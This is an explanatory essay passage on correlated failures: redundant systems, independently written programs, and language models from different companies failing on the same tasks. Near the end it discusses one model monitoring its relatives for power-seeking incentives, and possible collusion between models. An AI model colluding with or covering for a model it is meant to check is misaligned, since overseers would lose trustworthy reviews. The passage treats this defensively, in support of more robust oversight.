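| Independent | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| A tenth of each system's failures come from one shared cause | 8.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures happen only on the hardest 2% of days, when each system has an even chance of failing | 2% | 1 in 51,000 |
| All failures come from one shared cause | 1% | 1 in 100 |

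Whether shared failures are worse depends on how the hospital responds to them. If it had to close whenever any system failed, it would prefer the bottom row, where at least one system fails on only 1 percent of days. But if staff cope with one failure by relying on the other nine systems, the top row is far safer. Even a small shared cause would make all ten fail together about once in three years, instead of practically never.

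The hospital could not learn which row it was in by testing each system separately, because each system fails on 1 percent of days in all four rows. Even records of how the systems fail together can take a long time to reveal the problem. In the second row, the hospital would have a 74 percent chance of never seeing all ten systems fail together in 300 days. Narrow tasks make individual systems easier to test, but that doesn't help much with the risk that they fail together.

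In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, independently written programs still tended to fail on the same inputs, so hiring different programmers may not prevent shared failures.

This can happen even if the programmers never communicate and make their mistakes independently, as long as some inputs are harder than others. Let p be the average chance that a newly written program fails on an input, and let V be the variance of that chance from one input to another. Then

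*chance that two programs both fail = p² + V*

If every input is equally difficult, V is zero and the programs fail together only by coincidence. Otherwise V is positive and they fail together more often. Suppose 98 percent of timesheets are easy and every payroll program handles them correctly. The other 2 percent are awkward, perhaps because a shift crosses midnight on the night the clocks change, and each program gets half of those wrong. Each program fails on 1 percent of all timesheets, but any two both fail on 0.5 percent. That is 50 times the 0.01 percent we would expect if their failures were independent.

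Language models seem to have the same problem. The six models in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* came from six companies, yet all six failed on the same tasks far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

The test has no human baseline, so it doesn't show that models are more alike than people are. But it suggests that buying software from several AI companies provides much less independence than the number of suppliers implies. It still provides some, since at least one of the other five models succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that Claude Fable 5, the strongest, failed.

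Shared failures do the most damage when one system is meant to protect against another's failure. A power company might install separate equipment to override its grid controller. If each fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if the same developer model wrote the software for both, and the override fails in half of the situations in which the controller fails, both fail together one time in 200.

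AI companies take a similar risk when they use a model to check its close relatives. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score whether training tasks might encourage Opus 4.6 to seek power. The tasks came from Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results. The scoring failed to cover a small minority of tasks, and none of the others scored above 18 out of 100. METR recommended using several different models for important reviews like this, ideally with people verifying the answers, in case one model missed something or models colluded.

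A company that buys many narrow systems should worry most about who wrote the software that enforces their permissions. If the developer model that wrote the payroll programs also wrote the software that enforces the bank's payment limit, one flaw in the model could make both fail. The bank could write that small piece of software itself, or keep using a version older than the developer model.
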